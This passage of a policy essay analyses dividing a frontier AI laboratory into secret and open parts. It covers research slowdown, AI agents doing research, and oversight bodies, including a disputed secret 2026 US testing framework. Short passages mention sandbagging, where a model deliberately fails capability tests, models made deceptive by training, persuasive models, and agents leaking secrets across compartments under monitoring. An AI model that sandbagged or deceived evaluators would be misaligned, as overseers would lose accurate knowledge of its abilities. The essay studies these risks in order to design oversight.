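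### Where the comparison breaks down

The bomb design that Klaus Fuchs passed to the Soviet Union still left it with years of work, because it had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium in large factories. Stolen AI methods would also leave a thief with work to do, but stealing weights would be like stealing a working bomb that anyone could duplicate. The atomic precedent therefore understates the danger of weights being stolen from a secret AI laboratory.

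A bomb laboratory also had no customers. Gibbons quotes two experts who argue that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of a powerful technology that anyone can use and improve. She adds that much of the harm from AI may come after a company releases a model, when people misuse it. Isolating the laboratory can't prevent people from misusing or distilling a released model.

The wartime government could demand far more from its staff than a government AI laboratory could today. Feynman recalled that his colleagues at Princeton stopped their own research to work on the bomb, and he joined because he feared Germany might build one first. Even then, Condon could return to his old job at Westinghouse. AI researchers today have many more choices. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that if a project sent top engineers to rural North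 Dakota, "they're going to go work at a startup". Two fences and censored mail would drive away many of the people the core needed.

The last difference is that the Manhattan Project had a definite goal, though this is easy to exaggerate. Its scientists began without knowing for certain that a bomb would work. By April 1943 the government had decided to build a plant to produce plutonium, but the scientists hadn't yet measured how many neutrons plutonium released when it split. They completed that measurement in July. They also pursued a bomb made from a compound of uranium and hydrogen, which turned out to be a poor weapon.

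But they could list the main questions they had to answer, and a successful explosion would show that they had finished. That made it easier to decide in advance who needed to know what. Researchers trying to improve a general AI model may not know which measurement matters until they have seen it.

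## Whether frontier model work can be divided

Frontier researchers often can't predict whose results they will need, but this causes much more trouble in some jobs than in others. Someone improving a chat window can work for months without knowing how colleagues trained the model. But fixing a failing training run may require knowing about last week's change to the data, a faulty batch of network cables and an experiment that another team abandoned.

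### Eight kinds of work

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks that people at frontier companies do, from writing code for experiments to watching training runs for problems. The researchers considered sorting the list by stage of training but decided against it, partly because many tasks would appear under several stages. For the same reason, a laboratory that gave each stage its own compartment would have to hire separate people to do the same job in each, or admit the same people to several.

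Dividing the laboratory by type of work is more promising. The table rates eight types by how much they depend on the current model's weights, on other teams' results and on repeating experiments quickly. "Easy" means the annex could do most of the work with an occasional review. "Costly" means the core and annex could share it but would lose time or miss useful combinations. "Impractical" means the laboratory should keep nearly all of it in the core. These are rough judgements, since nobody has measured the effects of dividing each task.

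| Work | Current weights | Other teams' results | Fast repetition | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture research | Rarely needed | Very important | Very important | Costly |
| Data preparation | Sometimes, to write or filter data | Very important for choosing the mix | Fairly important | Costly, though collecting data is easy |
| Large training runs | Always needed | Very important | Less important, but faults need quick repair | Impractical |
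| Reinforcement learning | Always needed | Very important | Very important | Impractical, though writing practice tasks is easy |
| Cluster engineering | Not needed directly, but the machines hold them | Fairly important | Very important when something breaks | Costly |
| Evaluation | Usually only the model's answers | Less important | Fairly important | Easy, except for tests of dangerous abilities |
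| Interpretability | Needed to study the current model | Fairly important | Very important | Costly |
| Product work | Only the model's answers | Less important | Very important | Easy |

Product work is easy to separate because a team can build an application around a model it reaches through an interface. Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI's Culture of Secrets and Chaos* describes how a team at OpenAI launched Codex, a coding product, in seven weeks, even though the company strictly divided its information among chat workspaces with layered permissions. Long hours may have made up for any time lost to these barriers, since one member of the team recalled working until 11 or midnight most nights.

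A barrier can even improve evaluation. If the people who train a model can see the test questions, some may end up in its training data, which would inflate its scores. Annex staff could write the tests, send them into the core and receive only scores. Tests of whether a model helps with weapons or hacking would stay in the core.

Outside evaluators can study a frontier laboratory's work with only partial access. METR, a non-profit that measures AI systems' abilities, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's staff examined internal performance data, computing and staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, but they didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

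METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reached a clear main conclusion, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company's reason, quoted in the report, was to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that some of the removed material is hard even to describe without revealing it. In a split laboratory, conclusions would probably cross the boundary much more easily than the evidence for them. A conclusion is often enough for an official who needs to know how capable a model is, but a researcher who wants to build on a result usually needs the evidence too.

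### Work that a boundary would slow

Architecture research seems suitable for an annex because researchers can train small models from scratch without access to the current weights. But improvements interact, so an annex researcher who makes a public design 5 percent more efficient can't know whether the core's secret recipe already provides the same gain.

Compartments inside the core cause a similar problem. Suppose the laboratory has ten secret improvements and divides them equally between two compartments. Two changes that each help alone may cancel each other out, so someone has to test the promising pairs together. Ten improvements form 45 pairs, but each compartment can test only 10 of them. The other 25 pairs combine improvements from different compartments, so neither compartment can test them alone. A few people admitted to both could run those tests, but they would then know all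 ten secrets.

Data preparation is easier to divide. Annex staff can find, license and clean text without knowing how the core will use it. Choosing the mix of data is harder to separate, as Dr. Chen's case showed, because it depends on what other teams have learned from training. Developers also use AI models to write training data. If the annex used the core's best model for this, it would need that model's answers in bulk, and anyone who stole those answers could use them for distillation.

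Cluster engineers rarely need to know what a training run is for, but they have to control the machines that hold the weights. They could write and test most of their software on a smaller open cluster, as Livermore's scientists do. Some faults appear only when tens of thousands of chips work together, though, and engineers have to fix those quickly. At $2 per chip per hour, leaving 50,000 chips idle for three hours costs $300,000, and leaving them idle for three days while somebody reviews a message to the annex would cost $7.2 million. The engineers who keep the main cluster running therefore belong in the core.

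For interpretability, the annex would have to use older or public models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that interpretability might be the one area of safety work where researchers had made a lot of progress without frontier models. But he added that powerful models were useful for explaining what happens inside weaker ones. The annex could study the internals of a public model and use the core's model, through an interface, to help interpret them. Someone in the core would still have to check whether the findings held for the newest model.

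### Work that should stay together

A large training run combines the choices of almost every other team, and the people running it handle the weights all the time. Dividing this work between the cleared and open parts would make someone responsible for an expensive run while hiding from them some of the reasons it might fail.

Reinforcement learning is at least as hard to divide. The model attempts tasks, software or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The attempts have to come from a recent version of the model, because the model learns less from attempts by older versions. The laboratory therefore keeps sending updated weights from the chips that train the model to the chips that run it.

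If those chips were at different secure sites, the updates might have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate about reinforcement learning with one such exchange a day. A run that needs 1,000 exchanges would take about a week at one every ten minutes, but almost three years at one a day unless each site could do much more training between exchanges.

The annex could still write practice tasks, such as programming exercises with automatic tests. Its staff would need to know roughly how hard to make them, because a model learns little from tasks it always passes or always fails. The core could send back the share of attempts that succeeded without sending the attempts themselves.

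### How secrecy affects teams

OpenAI and Anthropic have both used compartments. OpenAI called its version "information tenting" and applied it to the o1 project. Some staff found the restrictions almost impossible to work with, according to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. One person told the Financial Times, "You either had everything or nothing." City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* also reports that the system frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration.

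None of these accounts measures the delay. OpenAI still released o1 before its rivals had a competitive reasoning model, so the restrictions evidently didn't cripple the project, though it might have finished sooner without them. The company later refined the restrictions. The complaint about "everything or nothing" suggests that a laboratory could share a particular result with people without admitting them to the whole project. Someone would then have to decide which results to release, so the laboratory would need more reviewers.

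Anthropic took a narrower approach. In the 2023 interview, Amodei said the company limited knowledge of each "compute multiplier", a method that makes training more efficient, to people who needed it. Very few people could leak all of these methods, though more could leak one. He thought that a company of 1,000 people who all knew every secret would certainly have both a leaker and a spy. His approach works best for a finished method, because an engineer can often run the code without knowing why it works. It works less well when researchers are looking for the next method, because they may need to know the results of earlier attempts.

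Information also gets around these company rules, so they may slow research less than they otherwise would. In Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, a researcher outside the large companies writes that friends at one AI company often supply "great gossip" about another. If people share secrets between rival companies, they probably share some between teams in the same company. A researcher who can't get an official answer may learn enough over lunch to avoid a failed experiment. A government core would punish such conversations more severely, so it would be safer and slower than the companies' experience suggests.

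Companies can also correct a badly placed barrier quickly. If a manager finds that a data researcher needs to know about a training method, the company can give the researcher access that afternoon. A government laboratory might have to wait months for a clearance, and some foreign researchers could never get one. This difference may matter more than the written rules, because nobody will place every barrier correctly at the start.

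The number of barriers also affects how quickly the laboratory can work. The eight types of work in the table form 28 pairs that might need to share results. If evaluation and product work moved to the annex and the other six types shared one core, the boundary would separate 12 of those pairs. If each type had its own compartment, all 28 would be separated. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that a company could adopt their third level of protection, which includes formal data classification and programmes against disloyal staff, and remain recognisable, but that the top two levels would change how the organisation works. A single strong boundary around a fairly open core, like the fence at Los Alamos, would therefore probably slow the work less than many internal walls.

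### A calculation of lost speed

A simple calculation shows how these delays add up. Suppose a research cycle, from an idea to a usable result, takes five days. Suppose also that 30 percent of cycles need a boundary review lasting three days. The average cycle then takes

5 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.9 days

Researchers complete 5/5.9, or about 85 percent, as many cycles as before. Now suppose that 40 percent of researchers can work only in the annex, the same share as the foreign nationals in the invented laboratory, and that each contributes half as much to frontier work as they would in an undivided laboratory. Effective labour falls to

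0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

Together, the two losses reduce the laboratory's output to 68 percent (0.85 × 0.8), so it loses nearly four months of progress a year.

All the inputs are invented, so the rows below vary them to show how much each matters. Each row changes only the assumptions listed in it.

| Assumptions | Output lost | Months of progress lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 32% | 3.9 |
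| Reviews take 1 day | 25% | 2.9 |
| Reviews take 10 days | 50% | 6.0 |
| Only annex researchers wait for reviews | 23% | 2.8 |
| The annex has 20 percent of the researchers | 24% | 2.8 |
| Annex researchers contribute 80 percent as much | 22% | 2.6 |
| Annex researchers contribute nothing | 49% | 5.9 |
| 10 percent of cycles need a 1-day review; the annex has 20 percent of researchers, who contribute 80 percent as much | 6% | 0.7 |
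| 60 percent of cycles need a 5-day review; annex researchers contribute a quarter as much | 56% | 6.8 |

A good split might set the laboratory back less than a month a year, and a bad one more than six. Slow reviews do especially serious damage but are the easiest problem to fix, because the laboratory can hire more reviewers. How much annex researchers contribute depends more on what they work on. Someone who builds tests or products might contribute nearly as much as before, while a specialist in reinforcement learning might contribute very little.

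The table also gives a rough value for the annex. If the government has already decided to keep 40 percent of the researchers out of the core, the laboratory loses 5.9 months a year without their work and 3.9 months with an annex that gets half of that work. The annex therefore recovers two months a year, which can make it worth having even if the core should never have excluded so many people.

The whole split is worthwhile only if it keeps more than 3.9 months' worth of progress a year from reaching a rival. Suppose a rival would steal half of an undivided laboratory's progress, or six months' worth a year. The split laboratory makes only 8.1 months' worth of progress a year. If the rival steals 10 percent of that, it gets 0.8 months' worth, so the split prevents 5.2 months' worth of theft and is worthwhile. If the rival still steals 30 percent, the split prevents only 3.6 months' worth,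 which is too little to justify it.

This comparison still favors the split too much, because an undivided laboratory can also vet its staff, limit outgoing connections and monitor its network. Suppose those measures reduce the stolen share from half to 30 percent with little delay. The laboratory would then lose 3.6 months' worth of progress a year to theft. Even a split that cut the stolen share to 10 percent could prevent only another 2.8 months of theft, less than the 3.9 months of progress lost to the split itself. A designer should therefore compare a split with the best undivided security available rather than with an unprotected laboratory.

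The calculation leaves out some things that would reduce the loss. Researchers can do other work while they wait for a review. If half of the waiting time is productive, the loss falls from 32 to 27 percent. A shortage of chips may also limit research more than a shortage of people. In that case, losing a fifth of the labour would reduce output by less than a fifth, because the remaining researchers would use the freed chips.

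The calculation omits other factors that would make the loss larger. If researchers waste another 10 percent of their cycles on ideas that colleagues have already rejected, because those results were hidden from them, the total loss rises to 39 percent. The calculation also can't account for a discovery missed because the two people who could have made it never talk.

### AI systems that do research

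AI systems now do some of the work that a laboratory would divide between its cleared and open parts. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports Anthropic's estimate that its AI system Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from about 1 percent earlier in the year. The company used Epoch AI's scale, on which an AI system "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. Claude worked with people on more than 90 percent of the research but did none of it fully autonomously.

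METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica notes that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the test results, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Even at the low end, a laboratory that kept its researchers from using AI would lose some speed.

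Having AI lead more of the work could make a split easier because fewer people would need access. Suppose the hypothetical laboratory's core has 300 people, and AI-led work needs a quarter as many people as other work. The core would then need about 240 people if AI led 26 percent of the work, and about 130 if it led 75 percent. Losing foreign researchers would also hurt less if AI agents could do much of their work.

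But each remaining person might have to see more. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal research platform at a time in August, and someone who supervises many agents may follow several projects at once. Suppose each of the original 300 people had access to one compartment, and each of the remaining 130 has access to three. If everyone is equally likely to betray the laboratory, the expected number of compartments leaked, counting a compartment once for each person who leaks it, rises by 30 percent despite the smaller staff.

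How much an agent needs to know depends on how open-ended its task is. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how employees take on more open-ended tasks as they gain experience, and uses the same progression to judge Claude. An agent repairing a broken export button needs only a few files. An agent investigating why a network slows down under heavy load might need records from several teams. An agent deciding what a team should build next quarter could need to know almost everything the laboratory has tried.

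Researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. That would suit compartments, since a programming task can often be assigned with a clear description and a small set of files.

Claude has since improved at broader judgements too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose good next steps at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. As agents improve at choosing what to try next, managers will be more tempted to show them results from every compartment, because agents are likely to choose worse with only part of the evidence.

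An AI agent with access to several compartments could carry secrets between them. Suppose it runs an architecture experiment in one compartment and then prepares data in another. If it keeps its notes, it could use the secret architecture in code that the data team reads. The laboratory can prevent this leak by starting a fresh copy of the agent for each compartment and giving it only that compartment's files. But the second copy then can't use what the first one learned, so a human supervisor still has to connect the two pieces of work.

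Detailed permissions would help. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked rules for what AI agents may do and access as the third most important AI security priority. KSL reports that Anthropic already screens every action its agents take on the main platform. In August, it made more than a billion screening decisions and blocked more than 21,000 actions, or about one in 47,000. A similar system could enforce many compartment rules immediately.

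But recognising a secret inside a useful summary is harder than blocking a forbidden command. A check for leaks that flagged one action in 10,000 would send human reviewers 100,000 cases a month.

Human reviews also slow research by a larger proportion when the research itself is faster. If agents shorten the research cycle from five days to one while 30 percent of cycles still need a three-day review, the average cycle takes 1.9 days including review. Reviews then reduce the number of cycles completed in a given time by 47 percent, compared with 15 percent when the research took five days. Reviews have to speed up along with the research, which probably means letting AI systems approve routine cases.

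### The case for dividing the work

A split laboratory needs one protected place for the model weights and the most valuable methods. Most product work and evaluation can happen elsewhere, as can much of the data collection and early architecture research. RAND's Sella Nevo told AI Frontiers that requiring everyone to work in a secure facility was "very, very far from what's actually being suggested".

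The boundary can also restrict what leaves the core more than what enters it. Core researchers can read everything the annex produces, after a security check, and everything that other scientists publish. The annex can't help them with secret problems, but they can still use its knowledge. If most reviews affect only what leaves the core, its researchers can keep working at nearly full speed.

Advanced AI may even make a closed core more practical. Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard mainly for a laboratory approaching fully automated AI research. They expect such a laboratory's best models to become more valuable for internal research than for sale. A developer that earns less from selling access to its newest model has less reason to connect it to the internet, where customers can copy its answers. AI agents inside the core could also replace some of the help researchers used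 to get from colleagues outside it.

On this view, a competent laboratory would have one open core with few internal barriers, an annex that does work suited to it, and reviewers who answer within a day. It would lose about 6 percent of its output, close to the table's best case. The split could then be worthwhile even if it saved less than a month of work a year from theft.

### The case against dividing it

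Opponents can reply that the easy tasks aren't the ones that keep a laboratory ahead. Reinforcement learning, large training runs and combining new methods all depend on people who know what their colleagues have found. If everyone who uses a valuable method has to join the core, the core will take in most of the important researchers, and the annex will get the least important work.

*Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an essay by a staff member at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how strict security could affect everyday work in such a core. Researchers would wait for approval to run experiments or use new tools, and a false alarm might lock them out of their workspace. They would have fewer colleagues to consult and would see fewer results from other teams. Some might enjoy the work less and lose the sense of a shared mission. The essay contains no measurements,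 but its author supports strong security and so has little reason to exaggerate these drawbacks.

The essay also predicts that limits on using the newest models for research will become a serious disadvantage once those models match human researchers. An annex confined to older models would then fall further behind. Suppose AI would double every researcher's output in an undivided laboratory, but helps only the core researchers in a split one. The split laboratory then has 70 percent of the undivided one's effective labour, instead of 80 percent. With the original review delays, its total loss rises from 32 to 41 percent.

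Losses of this size could erase the lead that better security is meant to protect. Suppose the laboratory starts six months ahead of a rival that progresses as fast as an undivided laboratory would. At the original loss of 3.9 months a year, the rival catches up in about 19 months without stealing anything.

The optimistic and pessimistic arguments about dividing frontier model work are both plausible because they apply to different designs. The optimistic argument fits a large cleared part whose researchers talk freely, and the pessimistic one fits a cleared part that is split into many compartments and excludes many people whose work is hard to separate. Clearing more people and letting them share more with each other would avoid much of the delay that division causes. But a spy in the cleared part would then learn more, so the choice still depends on how well the laboratory can vet its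 staff.

### Observations that could decide between them

Companies could use their own records to trace which unpublished results each of their 50 most valuable recent improvements relied on. If only five of those improvements combined results from separate teams, compartments would probably do limited damage, but if 30 did, dividing those teams would be a serious mistake.

| Observation | Evidence that division works | Evidence that it cripples research |
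|---|---|---|
| Origins of major improvements | Most come from one team | Most combine secret results from several teams |
| Speed after a company tightens its compartments | It recovers within a few months | It stays lower, or staff bypass the rules |
| Annex ideas tested in the core | Many still work on the largest models | Few do, or the core already knows about them |
| Files that research agents need | Usually from one compartment | Usually from several |

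A study of past work may miss unrecorded conversations that led to improvements, so a trial would be more reliable. A company could randomly put half of 100 similar projects behind a simulated boundary for six months, with the same reviews that a government laboratory would use. It could then compare how long the projects took and how good the results were. Measuring only speed would miss cases like Dr. Chen's, in which a researcher finishes on time but collects the wrong data.

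The same trial could test whether the boundary improves security. Hired attackers could try to obtain harmless but realistic secrets from both sets of projects by hacking, persuading staff to talk or tricking AI agents. If the boundary slowed work by 15 percent and hardly reduced the number of secrets stolen, the government would have a good reason not to build it. A large reduction would be more encouraging, though hired attackers can't reproduce everything a foreign intelligence service might do.

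Some relevant evidence may already exist. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public report, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He suggests that Congress should want to see the full version. A government planning a split laboratory would have a particular reason to ask for it, because the removed analysis might show whether Anthropic's researchers are mostly waiting for chips, colleagues' results or approval.

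## Safety research and oversight in a closed programme

A split would also slow the people who look for faults in the laboratory's models. If they have to wait because of the boundary, other teams may keep training or using a model whose faults no one has found yet.

Suppose an evaluator finds that the newest model does worse on hacking tests than its predecessor. The model may really be less capable, perhaps because the data team removed the examples it would have learned from. Post-training may have taught it to refuse such requests while leaving the ability intact. The model may also have recognised the test and failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that sandbagging could undermine tests done before a model is deployed.

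To tell these explanations apart, Osei needs a copy of the model saved before post-training, a list of what the data team removed and the records of the training run. In a laboratory with strict compartments, three different teams would hold these, and she might not know that the data had changed. She also depends on those teams to be honest about their failures. A team that has spent months on a method has little reason to volunteer that the method made the model more deceptive, and it can use need-to-know as a respectable excuse for keeping quiet.

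### Where to put safety researchers

| Place | What they can study | What they miss | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | The current model, and its weights if they have permission | Results from other compartments | They may report to the managers whose work they criticise |
| Annex | Public and older models, and the current model's answers | Current weights, training records, tests of dangerous abilities | The core can ignore their findings as out of date |
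| A compartment that can see across the others | Everything | Criticism from colleagues outside the laboratory | Any one of them could leak everything |

The annex suits work on general methods. Hastings-Woodhouse would put one such project outside the core, probably in an Energy Department laboratory such as Sandia. Its staff would develop ways to check whether countries were obeying a treaty limiting AI, for example by spotting secret training runs from their energy use. She argues that this work is less sensitive than the models themselves, so the staff would need less strict clearances and could collaborate with foreign projects.

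In her plan, research on making the project's own models behave as intended stays inside the core, with a separate team for each approach because nobody knows which will succeed. The teams would meet regularly and could merge if one approach looked especially promising. Strict compartments would prevent much of this collaboration, so safety teams should share a single compartment even if the teams that build the models don't.

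The third arrangement would have helped Osei most, but the people who can see every compartment would be an attractive target for spies. Suppose there are 12 of them and, as in the earlier calculation for citizens, a foreign state has a 0.2 percent chance of recruiting each one in a year. The chance of at least one recruit that year is about 2.4 percent, or 1.2 percent if good vetting halves the risk. Both figures are low, but one recruit could take secrets from the whole laboratory. The laboratory could reduce the damage by letting the 12 open any file when they need it and recording each request, instead of giving them copies of everything.

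A sensible design would probably use all three places. Most safety researchers would work in the core beside the people who train the models, and the annex would develop methods. The dozen people with access to everything would report to someone other than the head of research.

Outside evaluators need enough access to disagree with the laboratory, and they can't do that if the laboratory chooses what they see. If a model behaves dangerously in 10 percent of attempts and the laboratory runs 20 batches of ten attempts each, about seven batches will contain no dangerous behaviour by chance (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). An evaluator who saw only those seven would count 70 safe attempts and might conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the true rate was below about 4 percent.

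A laboratory could mislead its evaluators without falsifying anything, by showing them only selected test results. The evaluators' contract should therefore let them choose some of the tests and learn how many the laboratory ran. They should also be free to say publicly that they disagree with the laboratory, even if the evidence has to stay secret. Such statements can still be useful, because METR's conclusions about Anthropic were useful even after the company had removed much of the evidence.

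### Reports that nobody knows are due

Hastings-Woodhouse's 2025 design for a centralised project includes several ways for staff to raise an alarm and for others to act on it. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders, its auditors and a separate risk-monitoring team at regular intervals, such as every quarter. They would also report whenever "effective compute" had grown by a set amount or a model showed an ability on a list drawn up in advance.

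The quarterly report works well in a divided laboratory because staff need only a calendar to know when it is due. Effective compute is harder to track because it rises with better methods as well as more chips. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that OpenAI's safety rules called for new tests each time effective compute doubled, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind waited for fourfold and sixfold increases, respectively. Suppose one compartment makes training 1.6 times as efficient, another improves the data for a gain of 1.5 times, and the next run uses 1.7 times as many chips. If the gains multiply, effective compute has roughly quadrupled, though no team has seen a doubling. Each compartment should therefore send its figure, without the method behind it, to one person who keeps the total.

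Teams can miss a dangerous ability in the same way. One team might learn that a model finds flaws in software, and another that it can work for days without help. Neither result may be on the list, but together they suggest that the model could carry out a long attack by itself. Both teams could follow their instructions and still miss the danger, like the workers at Oak Ridge, who didn't know to ask about purified uranium. Someone with access to both results has to look for such combinations.

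For urgent cases, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, the government's system for sending intelligence warnings to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to under an hour. A similar system would work in the core only if everyone who received the warnings already had permission to read about every compartment.

### Dissent under classification

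Researchers may have concerns that aren't emergencies, such as that a team is cutting corners or that managers have misread a test. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a channel that has to resolve such disagreements, because leaders can otherwise ignore a complaint. Her main model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews technical objections. The employee can appeal, and in her version could stay anonymous by having a surrogate argue the case.

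Anonymity would be hard to preserve in a small compartment. If eight people know about an experiment and one of them objects, a manager can often guess who. The surrogate and the panel would also need access to the compartment, and a manager who controlled the access list could delay the case or influence who heard it. The laboratory should instead admit a pool of panel members to every compartment in advance. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests using the internal auditors, who would need that access anyway.

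An employee whose concern wasn't resolved inside the laboratory would have few safe ways to raise it elsewhere. The Whistleblower Protection Act doesn't protect federal employees who publicly disclose information that an executive order requires to be kept secret, though they may take it to an inspector general. Staff of the National Security Agency and other intelligence agencies come under separate rules, so which agency ran the laboratory would affect how safely its staff could complain.

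Contractors have some protection under a 2013 defence law if they report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Such a danger is hard to prove with AI because experts disagree about how likely the dangers are, and it is even harder for someone who has seen only part of the evidence. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. She also wants Congress to state that the law covers dissent channels, a point that has not been tested.

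Even a better law might not help an employee who loses access. A manager in the core who couldn't dismiss a critic could instead end the critic's access to a compartment and say that the job no longer required it. Someone outside the management chain should have to approve any such removal while a complaint is open.

### Authority to pause

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's design, any member of the technical staff could stop a training run by asking one designated person. That person would stay away from the model while on duty, in case it had become good at persuading people. The employee might have to justify the pause to the auditors and risk monitors within an hour. A longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the board.

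Compartments harm this safeguard least, because one alarming observation is enough to trigger it. Staff who see only part of the work will raise more false alarms, but those are fairly cheap. If an idle cluster costs $100,000 an hour, as in the earlier example, one hour-long false alarm a week would cost about $5 million a year and take up less than 1 percent of the cluster's time. Restarting a run could add to that. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse the power, but a spy who could cause only short delays would probably be more useful to a foreign government by stealing secrets.

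A greater danger is that someone finds a fault and doesn't know which work to stop. If Osei discovers that a method makes models deceptive, she may not know that another compartment is using it in a large run. The designated person therefore has to know about every run, and staff must be able to ask for all work using the method to be halted.

The design also schedules stops before and after the large training run, before staff use the model internally, and before the model gets more permissions. At each stop, the technical teams must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that it is safe to continue. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. In a divided laboratory, the teams would also have to collect evidence from every compartment, and they might not be able to tell whether evidence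 was missing or just secret from them.

### A board and auditors who can see everything

The board would decide whether the project could pass each of these points. Congress would give it binding authority over technical safety but leave decisions about strategy and diplomacy to others. Most precedents are weaker. In 1945, four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the atomic bomb, but they weren't full members and their advice wasn't binding. The board that now oversees safety at nuclear weapons facilities can demand access and a response to its recommendations, but the Energy Department may reject them.

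Hastings-Woodhouse would give board members the same access to data centres, information and staff as on-site contractors. This isn't enough in a laboratory divided into compartments, because each contractor might see only one compartment. Limited access matters most for decisions that need a supermajority. If four of five members must agree and two can't see the evidence, those two must either vote without it or block the project. The law creating the board should therefore give its members a right of access to every compartment.

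Finding the members would be difficult too. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom hadn't heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and suggests recruiting from independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research. Members would also need clearances, so the government should start vetting candidates well before the project begins.

Internal audit fits a divided laboratory better than most of these safeguards, because auditors already expect to follow a decision from one team to the next. Federal inspectors general can demand records, issue subpoenas and hear from whistleblowers, but few of their staff know how to test a frontier model. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore consider creating a special inspector general with technical staff to look for ways the project's safety methods could fail. She would have a different team estimate the chance of catastrophe,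 so that people who wanted the project to proceed weren't also calculating its risk.

If the project were part of the Defense Department, the department's inspector general could investigate it. The inspector general reports findings to Congress twice a year and then releases them to the public with the sensitive parts removed. But the defence secretary may block these investigations on national security grounds, and need only explain the decision to Congress afterwards.

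### The secret testing framework of 2026

Secrecy can extend to the government's own rules for testing frontier models. In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump told three agencies to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models could hack. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the agencies would also set the level at which a model became a "covered frontier model". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before release, and selected "trusted partners" would get early access.

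The order classified only the tests in the framework, but the White House decided not to publish the rest either. An unnamed official told Axios that officials weren't going to "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified. Officials had already told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story described by Gizmodo.

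Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the framework. On 4 August officials went through the finished version with a group of companies. People briefed on the meetings told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define either term. During the government's review, a developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit its own employees' access. If that limit applied to safety staff, the people who knew the model best might be unable to test it while officials did.

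The White House's decision not to publicly release its AI model evaluation framework drew objections from people who agree on little else. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Adam Thierer, who opposes central control of AI, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. Smaller and open-source developers worried that the rules would favour a few large companies (Fortune, 2026).

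Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask which laws officials were relying on, whether independent experts could take part in the testing and how a company could appeal (U.S. Senate, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They argued that customers who couldn't predict when they might lose access to an American model would turn to Chinese ones.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) argued that models were already going through the secret review, and that independent evaluators and California legislators had to make decisions without knowing the rules. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government then released 132 pages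 with almost everything blacked out.

After the two sides agreed on a narrower request, the government refused it entirely on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes 30 records, 60 pages in all:

- The framework itself is seven pages long. The government cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, and the privacy of internal advice.
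- Another seven pages are a draft executive order, which the government cited as the record of its legal authority. It withheld this as internal and legal advice.
- The other 46 pages are messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access. The government said that the names came from confidential customer lists, and again cited national security and the 2015 law.

The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, so officials may have classified the framework after one of them described it as unclassified. Executive Order 13526 allows this even after someone has requested the document, if a senior official takes part, but forbids it when the purpose is to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment. An outsider can't tell whether officials followed these rules, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

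### Concentrated power and dangerous findings

Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer in the case, told Marcus that secret rules known only to powerful officials and companies are "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". Her colleague Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, writes that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before. Neither shows that officials have misused this framework, but a company would struggle to prove unfair treatment without knowing the criteria.

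A national laboratory would create the same danger within one organisation, because its managers could decide what was safe and classify any evidence that they were wrong.

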